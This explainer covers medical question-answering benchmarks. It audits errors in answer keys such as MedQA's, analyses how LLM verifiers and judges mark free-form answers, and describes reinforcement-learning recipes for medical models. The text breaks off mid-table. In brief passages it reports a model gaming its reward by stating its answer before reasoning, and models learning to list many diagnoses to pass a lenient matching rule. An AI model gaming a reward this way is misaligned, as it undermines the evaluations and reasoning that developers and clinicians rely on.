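Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, checked the whole MedQA test set while evaluating Med-Gemini, Google's family of medical models. They recruited 18 US primary care physicians, and at least three answered each question. Each physician first saw the question and its four options, chose one or more answers, and noted whether anything was missing and, if so, whether it would have changed the answer. The physician then saw the answer key and decided whether to change the answer. The average time per question was 255 seconds.

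To combine the ratings, Saab and colleagues repeatedly drew committees of three raters for each question and counted a fault when the committee was unanimous. By this measure, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% had a wrong reference answer and 0.7% had more than one right answer. These faults total 7.4%, or about 94 of the 1,273 questions. The same physician could fill more than one seat on a committee, so a unanimous committee did not always mean that three different physicians agreed.

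The 2.9% could be too low because some physicians may have deferred to wrong answers in the key. Their answers overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards, though some physicians will have recognised a mistake of their own. The 2.9% could also be too high, because a primary care physician who spends four minutes on a specialist question may reject a correct answer.

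Removing the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that the model had matched the answer key on roughly four in five of them. A looser rule that let two of three raters exclude a question raised accuracy to 92.9% but discarded up to 20.9% of the test.

Examples from Warner and colleagues' suite of benchmarks help explain how a model can match the answer key on a faulty question. For the suite, a practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA, another set of healthcare exam questions. One MedQA question describes a man with chest pain, a fast irregular pulse and a blood pressure of 85/55, and refers to an ECG that the dataset does not include. The physician judged it impossible to answer, but a test-taker could reasonably guess that the man needs an electric shock to restore his heart rhythm, because doctors often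 treat unstable patients with a fast irregular pulse that way. A clearer example of a faulty MedQA question asks which other finding is likely in a woman who is embarrassed about her nails, when the only clue is a missing photograph.

The MedMCQA examples have more basic faults. One question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth below the gum line, but its four options are just "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another asks when "blockers" are indicated, presumably meaning beta blockers, and a third asks for the concentration of an eye drop without giving units. In CareQA, the keyed answer for an abscess near the anus is surgical drainage alone, while the physician would add antibiotics because the patient has diabetes and dying skin over the abscess. Some of the PubMedQA examples are not questions. They seem to come from the program that turned paper titles into questions for PubMedQA's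 large artificial set, so they may be little evidence about the quality of the 1,000 expert-labelled questions.

Warner and colleagues give no error rate, and a single physician's selection of bad examples isn't enough to estimate one. The review is still useful as a list of faults to search for. A program could find many of them by looking for phrases such as "is shown" or for single-letter options.

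*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of worked solutions with expert notes on their errors, reports that clinicians often disagreed with MedQA's answer key. They answered 319 questions with web access, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. One clinician answered all of them and agreed with the key on 52.0%. Nine others split the same questions, and their agreement ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered gave the key's answer.

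These numbers do not mean that half of MedQA's key is wrong, because Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that GPT-4 had missed 80% of them according to the key. Like a difficulty filter, this raises the share of wrong reference answers. Suppose that 2.9% of a key is wrong and that a model misses 15% of all questions, including every one with a wrong answer in the key. Errors in the key then account for 19% of the model's misses. In a test where 80% of the questions are misses, about 15% of the reference answers would be wrong, about five times the rate in the full dataset. In addition, most of the clinicians were trained or practising in the UK, where some standards differ from those in a US exam.

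The clinicians in this study could see GPT-4's answer but not the key, and this may have influenced them. For the last 170 questions, they knew the model did badly on the set. On these, the clinician who answered every question agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians showed no such change.

### What a wrong key does to a score

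Let *a* be the share of questions that a model truly gets right and *e* the share with a wrong reference answer. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, and a wrong response never happens to match a wrong reference answer, then:

score = *a* × (1 − *e*)

If a quarter of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers 88% of the questions correctly scores 0.88 × 0.75 = 66%, and even a perfect model scores only 75%. With four answer options, a wrong response will sometimes match a wrong key by chance, which adds about one percentage point to the 66%.

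Ye and colleagues measured a loss of about this size in February 2026, when they tested four leading models on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old key, 16 to 23 points lower than against the corrected one.

Errors in the answer key also make models look more alike. If the key is wrong on 25% of questions and neither model repeats its mistakes, a model that is right on 88% of questions scores 66% and one that is right on 80% scores 60%, so a true gap of 8 points shrinks to 6. The ranking can even reverse if the weaker model has learned the key's mistakes. If that model gets 80% of the correctly keyed questions right and gives the key's wrong answer on half of the others, it scores 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, ahead of the better model's 66%.

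The effect is smaller on MedQA. If 2.9% of the key is wrong, a model that answers 95% of the questions correctly scores about 92%. Errors at that rate still make comparisons between the best models less reliable, because their scores often differ by only a point or two.

### A procedure for checking a key

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before using a key for tests or training.

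1. **Draw a random sample.** Questions that a model has flagged are useful for finding errors, but they cannot give the error rate of the whole key. The sample should cover every subject or calculator, and include questions that nobody suspects. About 300 questions is a reasonable start, as the table below shows. If the errors cluster in one calculator, the developer should check all of its questions.

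| Questions checked | 95% range if 3% are wrong | 95% range if 25% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 18% to 34% |
| 300 | 1.6% to 5.6% | 20% to 30% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% | 22% to 28% |

2. **Search the rest with models.** Several runs of a model that cannot see the key will find many more suspect answers at little cost. Using models from at least two companies makes it less likely that they all share the same mistake. Physicians should then review the largest disagreements, and the developer should report those results separately from the random sample.

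3. **Choose reviewers who know the exam's setting.** At least two physicians should answer each question, with a third to settle disagreements. They should practise in the country whose standards the exam follows, and in the right specialty where possible. At the pace of the MedQA study, three physicians would need about 64 hours between them for 300 questions. At 29 minutes per question, the same work would take 435 hours.

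4. **Hide the key at first.** Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the reference answer, then say whether they would change it and why. Keeping both answers lets the developer see how far the key swayed them. Reviewers should not see a model's answer at any point before they commit to their own.

5. **Record the type of fault.** If the key is simply wrong, the developer can correct it. If the note lacks a necessary value or the calculator does not suit the patient, the reference answer should become "unknown", and the prompt should tell models that they may give that reply. A multiple-choice question without such an option has to come out of the test. If several answers are defensible, the developer can accept all of them or reword the question to name the date or guideline.

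6. **Give each key a version number.** The developer should keep old versions available and publish a list of every changed or removed question with the reason, the guideline used and its date. Without that list, a perfect score on a reduced question set is hard to interpret.

MedCalc-Bench scores are hard to compare without knowing which version was used. The benchmark's developers began releasing revisions in November 2025, and Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations. In their tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the version.

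## Deciding whether a free-form answer matches the key

Even with a correct answer key, a developer needs a verifier to decide whether each free-form answer agrees with it. The verifier takes the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and returns "match" or "no match". A false accept, which marks a wrong answer right, is usually the more harmful error in training because it rewards a medically wrong answer. A false reject withholds the reward for a correct answer, or trains the model to follow the key's wording.

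### Answers that are hard to mark

The question about the 51-year-old man with an enlarged heart, whose reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", shows most of the difficulties.

If the key is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a model might answer "a supraventricular tachyarrhythmia that has lasted for weeks", which means the same thing. A search for the exact key would reject that answer but accept "chronic supraventricular tachycardia is unlikely here", because it contains the key.

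Another model might answer "atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate". The man's ECG, an irregular rhythm without P waves, is typical of atrial fibrillation. In the broad sense of the term, atrial fibrillation is a kind of supraventricular tachycardia, so this answer is narrower than the key and arguably better. But some doctors use the term in a way that excludes atrial fibrillation, and a verifier can only tell that the answer fits if it is given the ECG findings. The answer "an abnormal heart rhythm" is true, but too broad to show that the model knows the answer. The original options showed how specific an answer had to be, and removing them removes that information.

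A response such as "chronic supraventricular tachycardia, heavy drinking or viral myocarditis" includes the key but doesn't single it out. A response can also give the right diagnosis and then add a mistake, such as advice to start verapamil, which doctors avoid when the heart pumps this weakly. The question didn't ask about treatment, so it is unclear whether the mistake should affect the grade.

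Finally, a model might answer "heavy drinking", a reasonable guess that isn't in the key. No matching rule can fix this, so the developer has to add the answer to the key or drop the question.

A key that is too narrow can lead a verifier to reject the more careful answer. In the CareQA question about an abscess, the key is drainage, but the reviewing physician would add antibiotics. A verifier that compares answers literally could accept "drainage" and reject "drainage and antibiotics".

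### Two matching rules

A written rule can settle most of these cases, but verifier prompts do not always include one. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare the response with the reference answer and reply "True" or "False". The prompt had no rule for lists, partial answers or added mistakes.

It also left out the question, which can make a response impossible to mark. Suppose the reference answer is "decreased" and the response says that renin falls while aldosterone rises. The verifier can't mark this response without the question, which specifies the hormone. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives "left ventricle" and "left" as two forms of one correct answer, but they are equivalent only if the question asks which ventricle.

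Consider two rules that a developer might write:

- **Mention rule:** accept the response if the reference answer, a synonym or a more specific form of it appears anywhere as a possible answer, even among alternatives.
- **Single-answer rule:** accept the response only if it settles on one answer, and that answer is the reference, a synonym or a more specific form that fits the case. Reject it if it adds advice that could harm the patient.

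| Response to the heart question | Mention rule | Single-answer rule |
|---|---|---|
| A supraventricular tachyarrhythmia that has lasted for weeks | Match | Match |
| Atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate | Match | Match |
| Chronic supraventricular tachycardia, heavy drinking or viral myocarditis | Match | No match |
| Chronic supraventricular tachycardia; start verapamil | Match | No match |
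| Heavy drinking | No match | No match |

The same five responses score 80% under the mention rule and 40% under the single-answer rule, so a free-form score means little unless the rule is stated with it. The mention rule suits questions that ask for a list of possible diagnoses. It is risky in training because a model can learn to name many diagnoses to raise the chance that one matches. The single-answer rule should still allow a response to express uncertainty. For example, "Most likely a chronic supraventricular tachycardia, but I would ask about alcohol" gives a single answer and should count as a match.

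### What an accuracy of 95% leaves open

Chen and colleagues hand-checked a sample of their GPT-4o verifier's decisions from stage 1 (supervised fine-tuning) and stage 2 (reinforcement learning). GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in stage 1 and 94.5% in stage 2, compared with 70.5% and 74.5% for exact match. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on 20,000 scored examples, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

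The reported accuracies include half percentage points, which implies 200 checked decisions per stage. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is 93.0% to 98.3% in stage 1 and 90.4% to 96.9% in stage 2. These intervals overlap, so the small drop between stages may be due to chance. The intervals for exact match are much lower, at 64% to 76% and 68% to 80%, so chance does not explain its lower accuracy.

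GPT-4o made 11 errors on 200 responses in stage 2, an accuracy of 94.5%, but Chen and colleagues do not divide the errors into false accepts and false rejects. Suppose 80 of the responses were wrong. The verifier would have rewarded 14% of them if all 11 errors were false accepts, and none if all 11 were false rejects.

A verifier's accuracy also depends on the share of responses that are correct. If 90% are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. This makes the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy hard to interpret. Exact match may be a safer reward than its 70.5% accuracy suggests if most of its errors are rejections of synonyms for the correct answer.

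False accepts also accumulate when a model can keep trying. When GPT-4o wrote the SFT examples in stage 1, it revised its answer until the verifier accepted one, and it could submit at least nine answers before the researchers discarded the question. If a wrong answer passes 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of nine wrong answers passes is 37%. False rejects did harm too, because after each rejection the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that a manual review had found its conclusion false, which would push it away from a correct answer.

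### Where experts and a judge disagree

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. In the study, 21 models gave free-form answers to exam questions chosen because they make sense without their options. DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as the LLM judge, the language model that marks the answers.

To check the judge, the researchers collected four other models' answers to questions from the final exam for medical graduates and the specialist exams. Six medical experts marked 200 answers each, with the reference answer in view. They discarded the question in 167 of the 1,200 cases, usually because it was poor or out of date. The researchers also removed one expert whose marks on a shared set of control answers differed from everyone else's. That left 743 answers, not counting the controls.

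The experts accepted 220 of these answers and the judge accepted 270. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.649. These three numbers are enough to work out the full table:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted | 187 | 33 | 220 |
| Experts rejected | 83 | 440 | 523 |
| Total | 270 | 473 | 743 |

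The judge agreed with the experts on 84% of the answers. It accepted 16% of the answers they considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. Almost a third of the answers it accepted were wrong according to the experts.

Errors at these rates distort scores in a predictable way. If a model truly gets a share *t* of the questions right, and the verifier has a false-accept rate *a* and a false-reject rate *r*, then:

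score = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

With the rates from the Polish test, a model that is right 10% of the time scores 23%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. The judge scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, which shrinks a 70-point gap to 48 points.

On the free-form questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1% across the exams, and only one other model averaged above 50%. If the same error rates applied to Qwen3.5-122B, its true score would be about 68%, but they may not apply, because the four models in the test were much smaller and probably made different mistakes. The paper also reports that Qwen3.5-122B's score dropped by about 30 points after changes to the multiple-choice questions, such as replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct".

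Lasik and colleagues then looked at why experts and judges disagree. A senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted seven other judge models, all of which gave the same verdict. The researchers excluded three because the key was out of date, and the physician labelled the rest:

| Feature of the answer | Answers | Expert accepted, judges rejected | Expert rejected, judges accepted |
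|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a valid reading of the question, but not the one behind the key | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Has a mistake in content that the question did not ask for | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Uses a medical term that does not exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Is less specific than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Misspells a medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Uses a real medical term wrongly | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Some answers appear in more than one row. The judges accepted all 14 answers whose extra content contained a mistake, and they might likewise accept the answer that recommends verapamil. Most of the answers they wrongly rejected were to questions that had become ambiguous without their answer options. Three of these questions asked which statement was incorrect, and the models had made up false statements.

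The exact counts deserve some caution. The expert whom the researchers removed from the main test supplied 28 of the 71 answers, including 13 of the 20 with a valid alternative reading. Some models also wrote poor Polish, so invented and misspelt terms may be rarer in English.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that the experts cared more about clinical and language errors, while the judges checked for overlap with the key. The two can therefore agree on a verdict for different reasons. An expert might reject an answer because its advice is dangerous, and a judge might reject it because it lacks a word from the key. They would disagree if the next model gave the same dangerous advice but included the word.

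### Judges that overrule the key

An LLM judge also has medical knowledge, which can conflict with the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on questions from four general question sets, replacing each reference answer with a wrong one. A random swap used an answer from elsewhere in the same set, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each judge then marked one response that agreed with the reference and one that did not. A judge that follows the reference should be equally accurate before and after the swap, and guessing would be right half the time.

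The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy before and after a random swap | Accuracy before and after a plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

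The judges often rejected responses that agreed with the swapped reference, and their accuracy fell most on these responses. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the new reference, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but tended not to when the reference conflicted with their own answer. Asking them to reason first, showing them examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Larger models were not consistently better, though GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the other judges in the table.

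None of the four question sets is medical, and many of the random swaps are absurd. Errors in a medical key are usually believable, so the plausible swaps are a closer comparison, and GPT-4o still lost 22 points on them. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o as their verifier, but they left the question out of the prompt, which may have given it less chance to form its own answer.

A judge that can overrule a wrong key will also overrule a correct one when its own knowledge is wrong or out of date, and the verdict alone does not show whether the key or the judge was wrong. The risk is greatest after a developer updates the key to a guideline newer than the judge's training data. A developer who wants the judge's opinion of the key should ask for it separately, as Ye and colleagues did in their audit of MedCalc-Bench.

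### Judges that err in different directions

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, checked a judge on questions about medical images. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received the image, the question, the reference answer and the response. They sampled 200 free-form responses from the SLAKE and PATH-VQA datasets, 100 that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. One of the researchers, who is not a clinician, then marked the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

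The researcher agreed with the judge on 96.5% of the responses, upholding 99 of the 100 accepts and overturning 6 of the 100 rejects. Even so, the judge's false-reject rate on PATH-VQA may be high, because it rejected 82% of all free-form responses there. Out of 1,000 responses, it would accept about 180 and reject 820. If 98% of the accepts and 6% of the rejects are right, as in the PATH-VQA half of the sample, there would be about 225 right answers, and the judge would reject 49 of them, a false-reject rate of 22%. Its false-accept rate would be only about 0.5%. The 6% is based on three responses, so the true false-reject rate could be from about 6% to 43%.

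Two other judges marked the same 200 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with the researcher on six, of which five were false accepts. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 16, of which 15 were false accepts. Only one of GPT-5-mini's seven errors was a false accept. By these results, Gemini 3 Flash would suit training least because it made the most false accepts, though its 92.0% agreement with the researcher is not far below the others'.

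A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini again with the same prompt, 5.5% of its verdicts changed, about as many as when they reworded the prompt. In Buskila (2026), *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, a judge with 20 billion parameters scored a sample of answers five times on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between the answers accounted for 94% of the variation in scores on one set of consumer health questions, but only 69% on a set about medications. The rest came from the judge's inconsistency.

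### A procedure for validating a verifier

A developer can't simply rely on another team's validation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement between judges and experts varied substantially from task to task. The evidence above suggests the following steps for a new dataset or model:

1. Write the matching rule before marking anything, with examples of lists, broader and narrower answers, and mistakes in extra content. Give the same rule to the verifier and the clinicians, and show both of them the question.
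2. Collect responses from the models that the verifier will mark. Sample equal numbers of accepts and rejects, with no more than one response per question. About 150 of each is a reasonable start. If clinicians overturn 3 of 150 accepts, the 95% range for that share is 0.7% to 5.7%.
3. Use two clinicians and a tie-breaker, as when checking a key, and hide the verifier's verdict from them. They should record separately whether the response matches the key and whether it is medically acceptable, with a reason for each. A response that is acceptable but doesn't match points to a fault in the key or the question.
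4. Work out the false-accept and false-reject rates from the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, as in the PATH-VQA example. Report both, with ranges, for each type of question. All seven disagreements in the image study fell in 4 of its 17 question types.
5. Run a second judge from another company on the full set and send a sample of the disagreements to the clinicians. Agreement between judges is not enough on its own. In the Polish study, the seven judges that all contradicted an expert came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.
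6. Run the verifier twice on the same responses to see how many verdicts change. Repeat the whole check after any change to the verifier or its prompt, and at later stages of training, because the model's answers will have changed too.

### When a simpler check is enough

Exact match works well when the model has to give an option letter in a fixed place. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared a string matcher with their judge on 107,641 responses to multiple-choice questions, and the two agreed on 98.8%. On yes-or-no and other short-answer questions, agreement fell to 93.8% for PATH-VQA and 90.8% for SLAKE. One researcher checked 150 of the disagreements across all three datasets and sided with the judge on 91%. For numbers and dates, a program with a stated tolerance is cheaper and more consistent than a judge.

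Exact match can also help with free-form answers as a first step. A program can accept a response when the whole final answer equals the reference or a clinician-approved synonym, and pass everything else to a judge. Comparing the whole answer avoids accepting responses that mention the key only to reject it. Running this check first also prevents exact matches from reaching a judge that might mark them wrong.

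A small verifier is attractive for training because reinforcement learning needs many verdicts. One pass through 20,000 questions, with eight responses to each, takes 160,000 verdicts. A small verifier is good enough if the developer has measured a low false-accept rate on responses from the model in training. Random errors partly cancel out over that many verdicts, but a consistent error, such as accepting every list that contains the key, does not. For a published score, a verifier that is wrong on several percent of the answers cannot separate models that differ by one or two points, so it makes sense to use a stronger judge and have clinicians check the answers to questions on which the models received different verdicts.

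## Training a model on the check

Once a developer has questions, a tested answer key and a verifier, they can use the verifier's verdicts to select reasoning for the model to imitate, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did both when they trained HuatuoGPT-o1. Zhang and colleagues skipped imitation and started with reinforcement learning. Later recipes mostly follow one of these two patterns.

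### Searching for reasoning that the verifier accepts

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write example reasoning for half of their 40,000 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought and an answer, and the verifier compared the answer with the key. If the verifier rejected the answer, a program randomly picked one of four strategies for GPT-4o to use: explore a new path, backtrack to an earlier step and continue from there, verify its current reasoning, or criticise and correct it. After three failed revisions the search restarted, and after three failed searches the researchers dropped the question.

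For the 51-year-old man with an enlarged heart, GPT-4o might first give a viral infection as the cause. After the verifier rejects that answer, GPT-4o might return to the irregular ECG and change its answer to a long-lasting fast heart rhythm, which the verifier accepts.

GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search, including its mistakes, as one continuous train of thought with phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", and added a formal answer. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to imitate 20,000 of these examples so that the models would learn to doubt a first answer and revise it. But GPT-4o had revised its answers because the verifier rejected them. The rewritten text omits that feedback, and the trained models have to decide when to revise without it.

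### Reinforcement with PPO

In the second stage, the SFT model answered the other 20,000 questions. A response earned 1 if the verifier accepted the answer, 0.1 if the verifier rejected it, and 0 if the model skipped the reasoning. The 0.1 rewards the model for reasoning before it answers, even when its answer is wrong.

The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes well-rewarded text more probable but limits the size of each change. It adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to increase this quantity:

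*J*(*θ*) = E[ (1/|*o*|) Σₜ min( *ρ*ₜ *A*ₜ , clip(*ρ*ₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ₜ ) ]

- E is the average over questions from the training set and the responses *o* that the model wrote to them before the update.
- |*o*| is the number of tokens in the response, and *t* counts through them.
- *ρ*ₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token *t*, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the response. Both depend on the question and the tokens before *t*.
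- *A*ₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected at that point.
- *ε* sets how far a probability can usefully move in one round. Chen and colleagues used 0.2, so "clip" holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the model wrote "nitrofurantoin" with a probability of 0.50 and the response earned a high reward. Raising that probability to 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2, increases *J*, but raising it further yields no more gain from this response. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases *J* only until the probability reaches 0.40.

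PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward from the text so far. If it predicts 0.4 and the response receives a reward of 1, the advantage is roughly +0.6.

The reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues write it for each token:

*r*ₜ = *R* − *β* log(*p*ₜ / *s*ₜ)

*R* is the verifier's reward, *p*ₜ is the probability the model in training gives the token, *s*ₜ is the probability under the starting model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues set *β* to 0.03 and used their SFT model as the starting point. One formula in their paper adds the penalty, but their algorithm subtracts it. Even at 0.03, the penalty builds up over a long response. If every token in a 712-token response became 5% more probable than under the starting model, the total penalty would be about 1.04, which cancels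 the whole reward for a right answer.

### What each stage added

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7% on MedQA at the start, 69.0% after SFT and 72.6% after reinforcement. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with less reasoning in the SFT examples, then applied the same reinforcement to each:

| Reasoning in the SFT examples | Average response length in tokens | MedQA after SFT | MedQA after reinforcement | Average gain from reinforcement on five benchmarks |
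|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the formal answer | 82 | 65.2% | 66.4% | 1.1 points |
| Simple chain of thought | 281 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 2.6 points |
| Complex chain of thought from the search | 712 | 69.0% | 72.6% | 3.6 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps more when the model reasons at greater length. The results are consistent with this, but the three versions differ in more than length. The simple chains appear to be GPT-4o's first attempts, some of which the verifier would have rejected, while the complex chains all end in an answer it accepted.

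Almost half of the total improvement in the table needed no reasoning. Imitating GPT-4o's formal answers raised the model's score from 58.7% to 65.2%. Training on the original exam questions with only the correct option as the target produced a score of just 60.0%, so the benefit came from the written answers and not from the key alone.

Reinforcement learning mattered more for the larger model. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3% across all the benchmarks at the start, 71.0% after SFT and 73.4% after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also repeated the method in Chinese with 40,000 new questions, and reinforcement learning added 1.8 to 3.6 points on four Chinese tests.

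Two alternatives to PPO scored lower on the 8-billion-parameter model. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, raised the five-benchmark average from 63.0% to 64.2%. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, reached 65.7%, and PPO reached 66.6%. PPO needs more memory because of its value model.

The whole recipe looks less effective when compared with prompting the untrained model to reason. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 11 biomedical benchmarks. It averaged 44.4% when answering directly and 51.6% when told to reason step by step. SFT on Chen and colleagues' examples gave 51.9%, and HuatuoGPT-o1 with reinforcement learning scored 52.9%. A one-line instruction therefore produced 7.2 of the 8.5 points gained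 over direct answering. Developers who report gains from training should compare the trained model with a starting model that was also prompted to reason.

### Reinforcement without examples

Med-RLVR, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025, tested whether reinforcement learning could produce medical reasoning without examples to imitate. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model from Alibaba trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The algorithm was again PPO, but the reward was simpler. A program gave −1 if the response did not put its reasoning and answer in the required fields, 0 if the format was right but the option letter was wrong, and 1 if both were right.

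When training also penalised wrong answer letters, accuracy fell slightly and the model more often stated the answer at the start of its reasoning, one of several ways it gamed the reward.

On the health part of MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the check beat the SFT model by about 8 points, or about 65 of 818 questions, which is too many to put down to chance. The two models scored about the same on MedQA, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model had learned shortcuts that work only there. The SFT model answered without reasoning, so a model trained by SFT on worked reasoning would have been a closer comparison.

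### GRPO and a worked example

Most recipes since then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. The model writes several responses to the same question, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, used it to train AlphaMed, a pair of medical models that, like Med-RLVR, learned from option letters without example reasoning. They give the objective as:

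*J*(*θ*) = E[ (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ min( *ρ*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ ) ]

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / sd(*R*)

*G* is the number of responses in the group, *o*ᵢ is response *i*, and *R*ᵢ is its reward. The mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of all the rewards in the group. The other symbols mean the same as in PPO, and *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability ratio for token *t* of response *i*. This version has no penalty for drift, though others subtract one.

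Suppose the model writes eight responses to the question about the pregnant woman and chooses nitrofurantoin, the correct answer, in two of them. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the two correct responses more probable and the other six less probable.

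Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a false claim in a correct response as much as the correct drug name. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) similarly notes that this kind of reward can reinforce a procedure that would fail if the case changed.

If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. Between those extremes, the advantages depend on how rare a right answer is:

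| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each wrong response | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training reinforces an answer most strongly when it is the only one of eight marked correct. This helps if the model has just found good reasoning for a hard question, but does harm if the model guessed or the verifier accepted a wrong answer.

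### Choosing how hard the questions should be

Developers using GRPO want questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, 99% of groups of eight responses will contain both right and wrong answers. At 5% or 95%, only about a third will, and the computing used for the other groups is wasted.

Many exam questions are either very easy or very hard for a given model. Liu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama attempt each training question five times. Of the 10,178 questions in MedQA, it got 1,970 right every time and 4,393 wrong every time, together 63% of the set. They then trained separate models on questions of different difficulty. On MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, accuracy was highest when the training set went up to moderately hard questions, and it fell when they added the hardest ones. On MedXpertQA, adding each harder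 level improved accuracy, and a model trained only on hard questions did better than those trained only on easy or medium ones.

This suggests mixing questions of different difficulty, as Liu and colleagues did in their final training set. They took all the MedQA training questions and 1,600 from each of six difficulty levels of MedMCQA. Part of the harm from the hardest questions may come from errors in the answer key, which are more common among questions a model always gets wrong.

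The benefit of adding training questions also depended on their source. Doubling a training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions raised average accuracy by 0.9 points when the questions came from MedQA and 1.4 points when they came from MedMCQA, but not when they came from PubMedQA. The PubMedQA questions were from the part of that dataset that a program wrote and labelled. The model's reward on them levelled off after about 20 training steps, and the share of questions with mixed results fell quickly.

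In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models for medical text and images. For reinforcement learning on the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, they favored questions of medium difficulty, which the model got right in three to five of eight attempts. They also kept a few easy questions so that the model would not forget what it had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

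The number of answer options affects how well such a filter works. A model that guesses blindly will get three to five right answers on 32% of questions with four options, but on only 4% of questions with ten. A middling success rate on a four-option question may therefore reflect luck.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

The main design has changed little since Med-RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which developers match answers directly for closed questions and use an LLM judge where that is impractical. The recipes differ mainly in their questions and rewards:

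| Model or environment | Starting point | Questions for reinforcement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Llama 3.1 after medical SFT | 20,000 free-form | 1 right, 0.1 wrong, 0 without reasoning |
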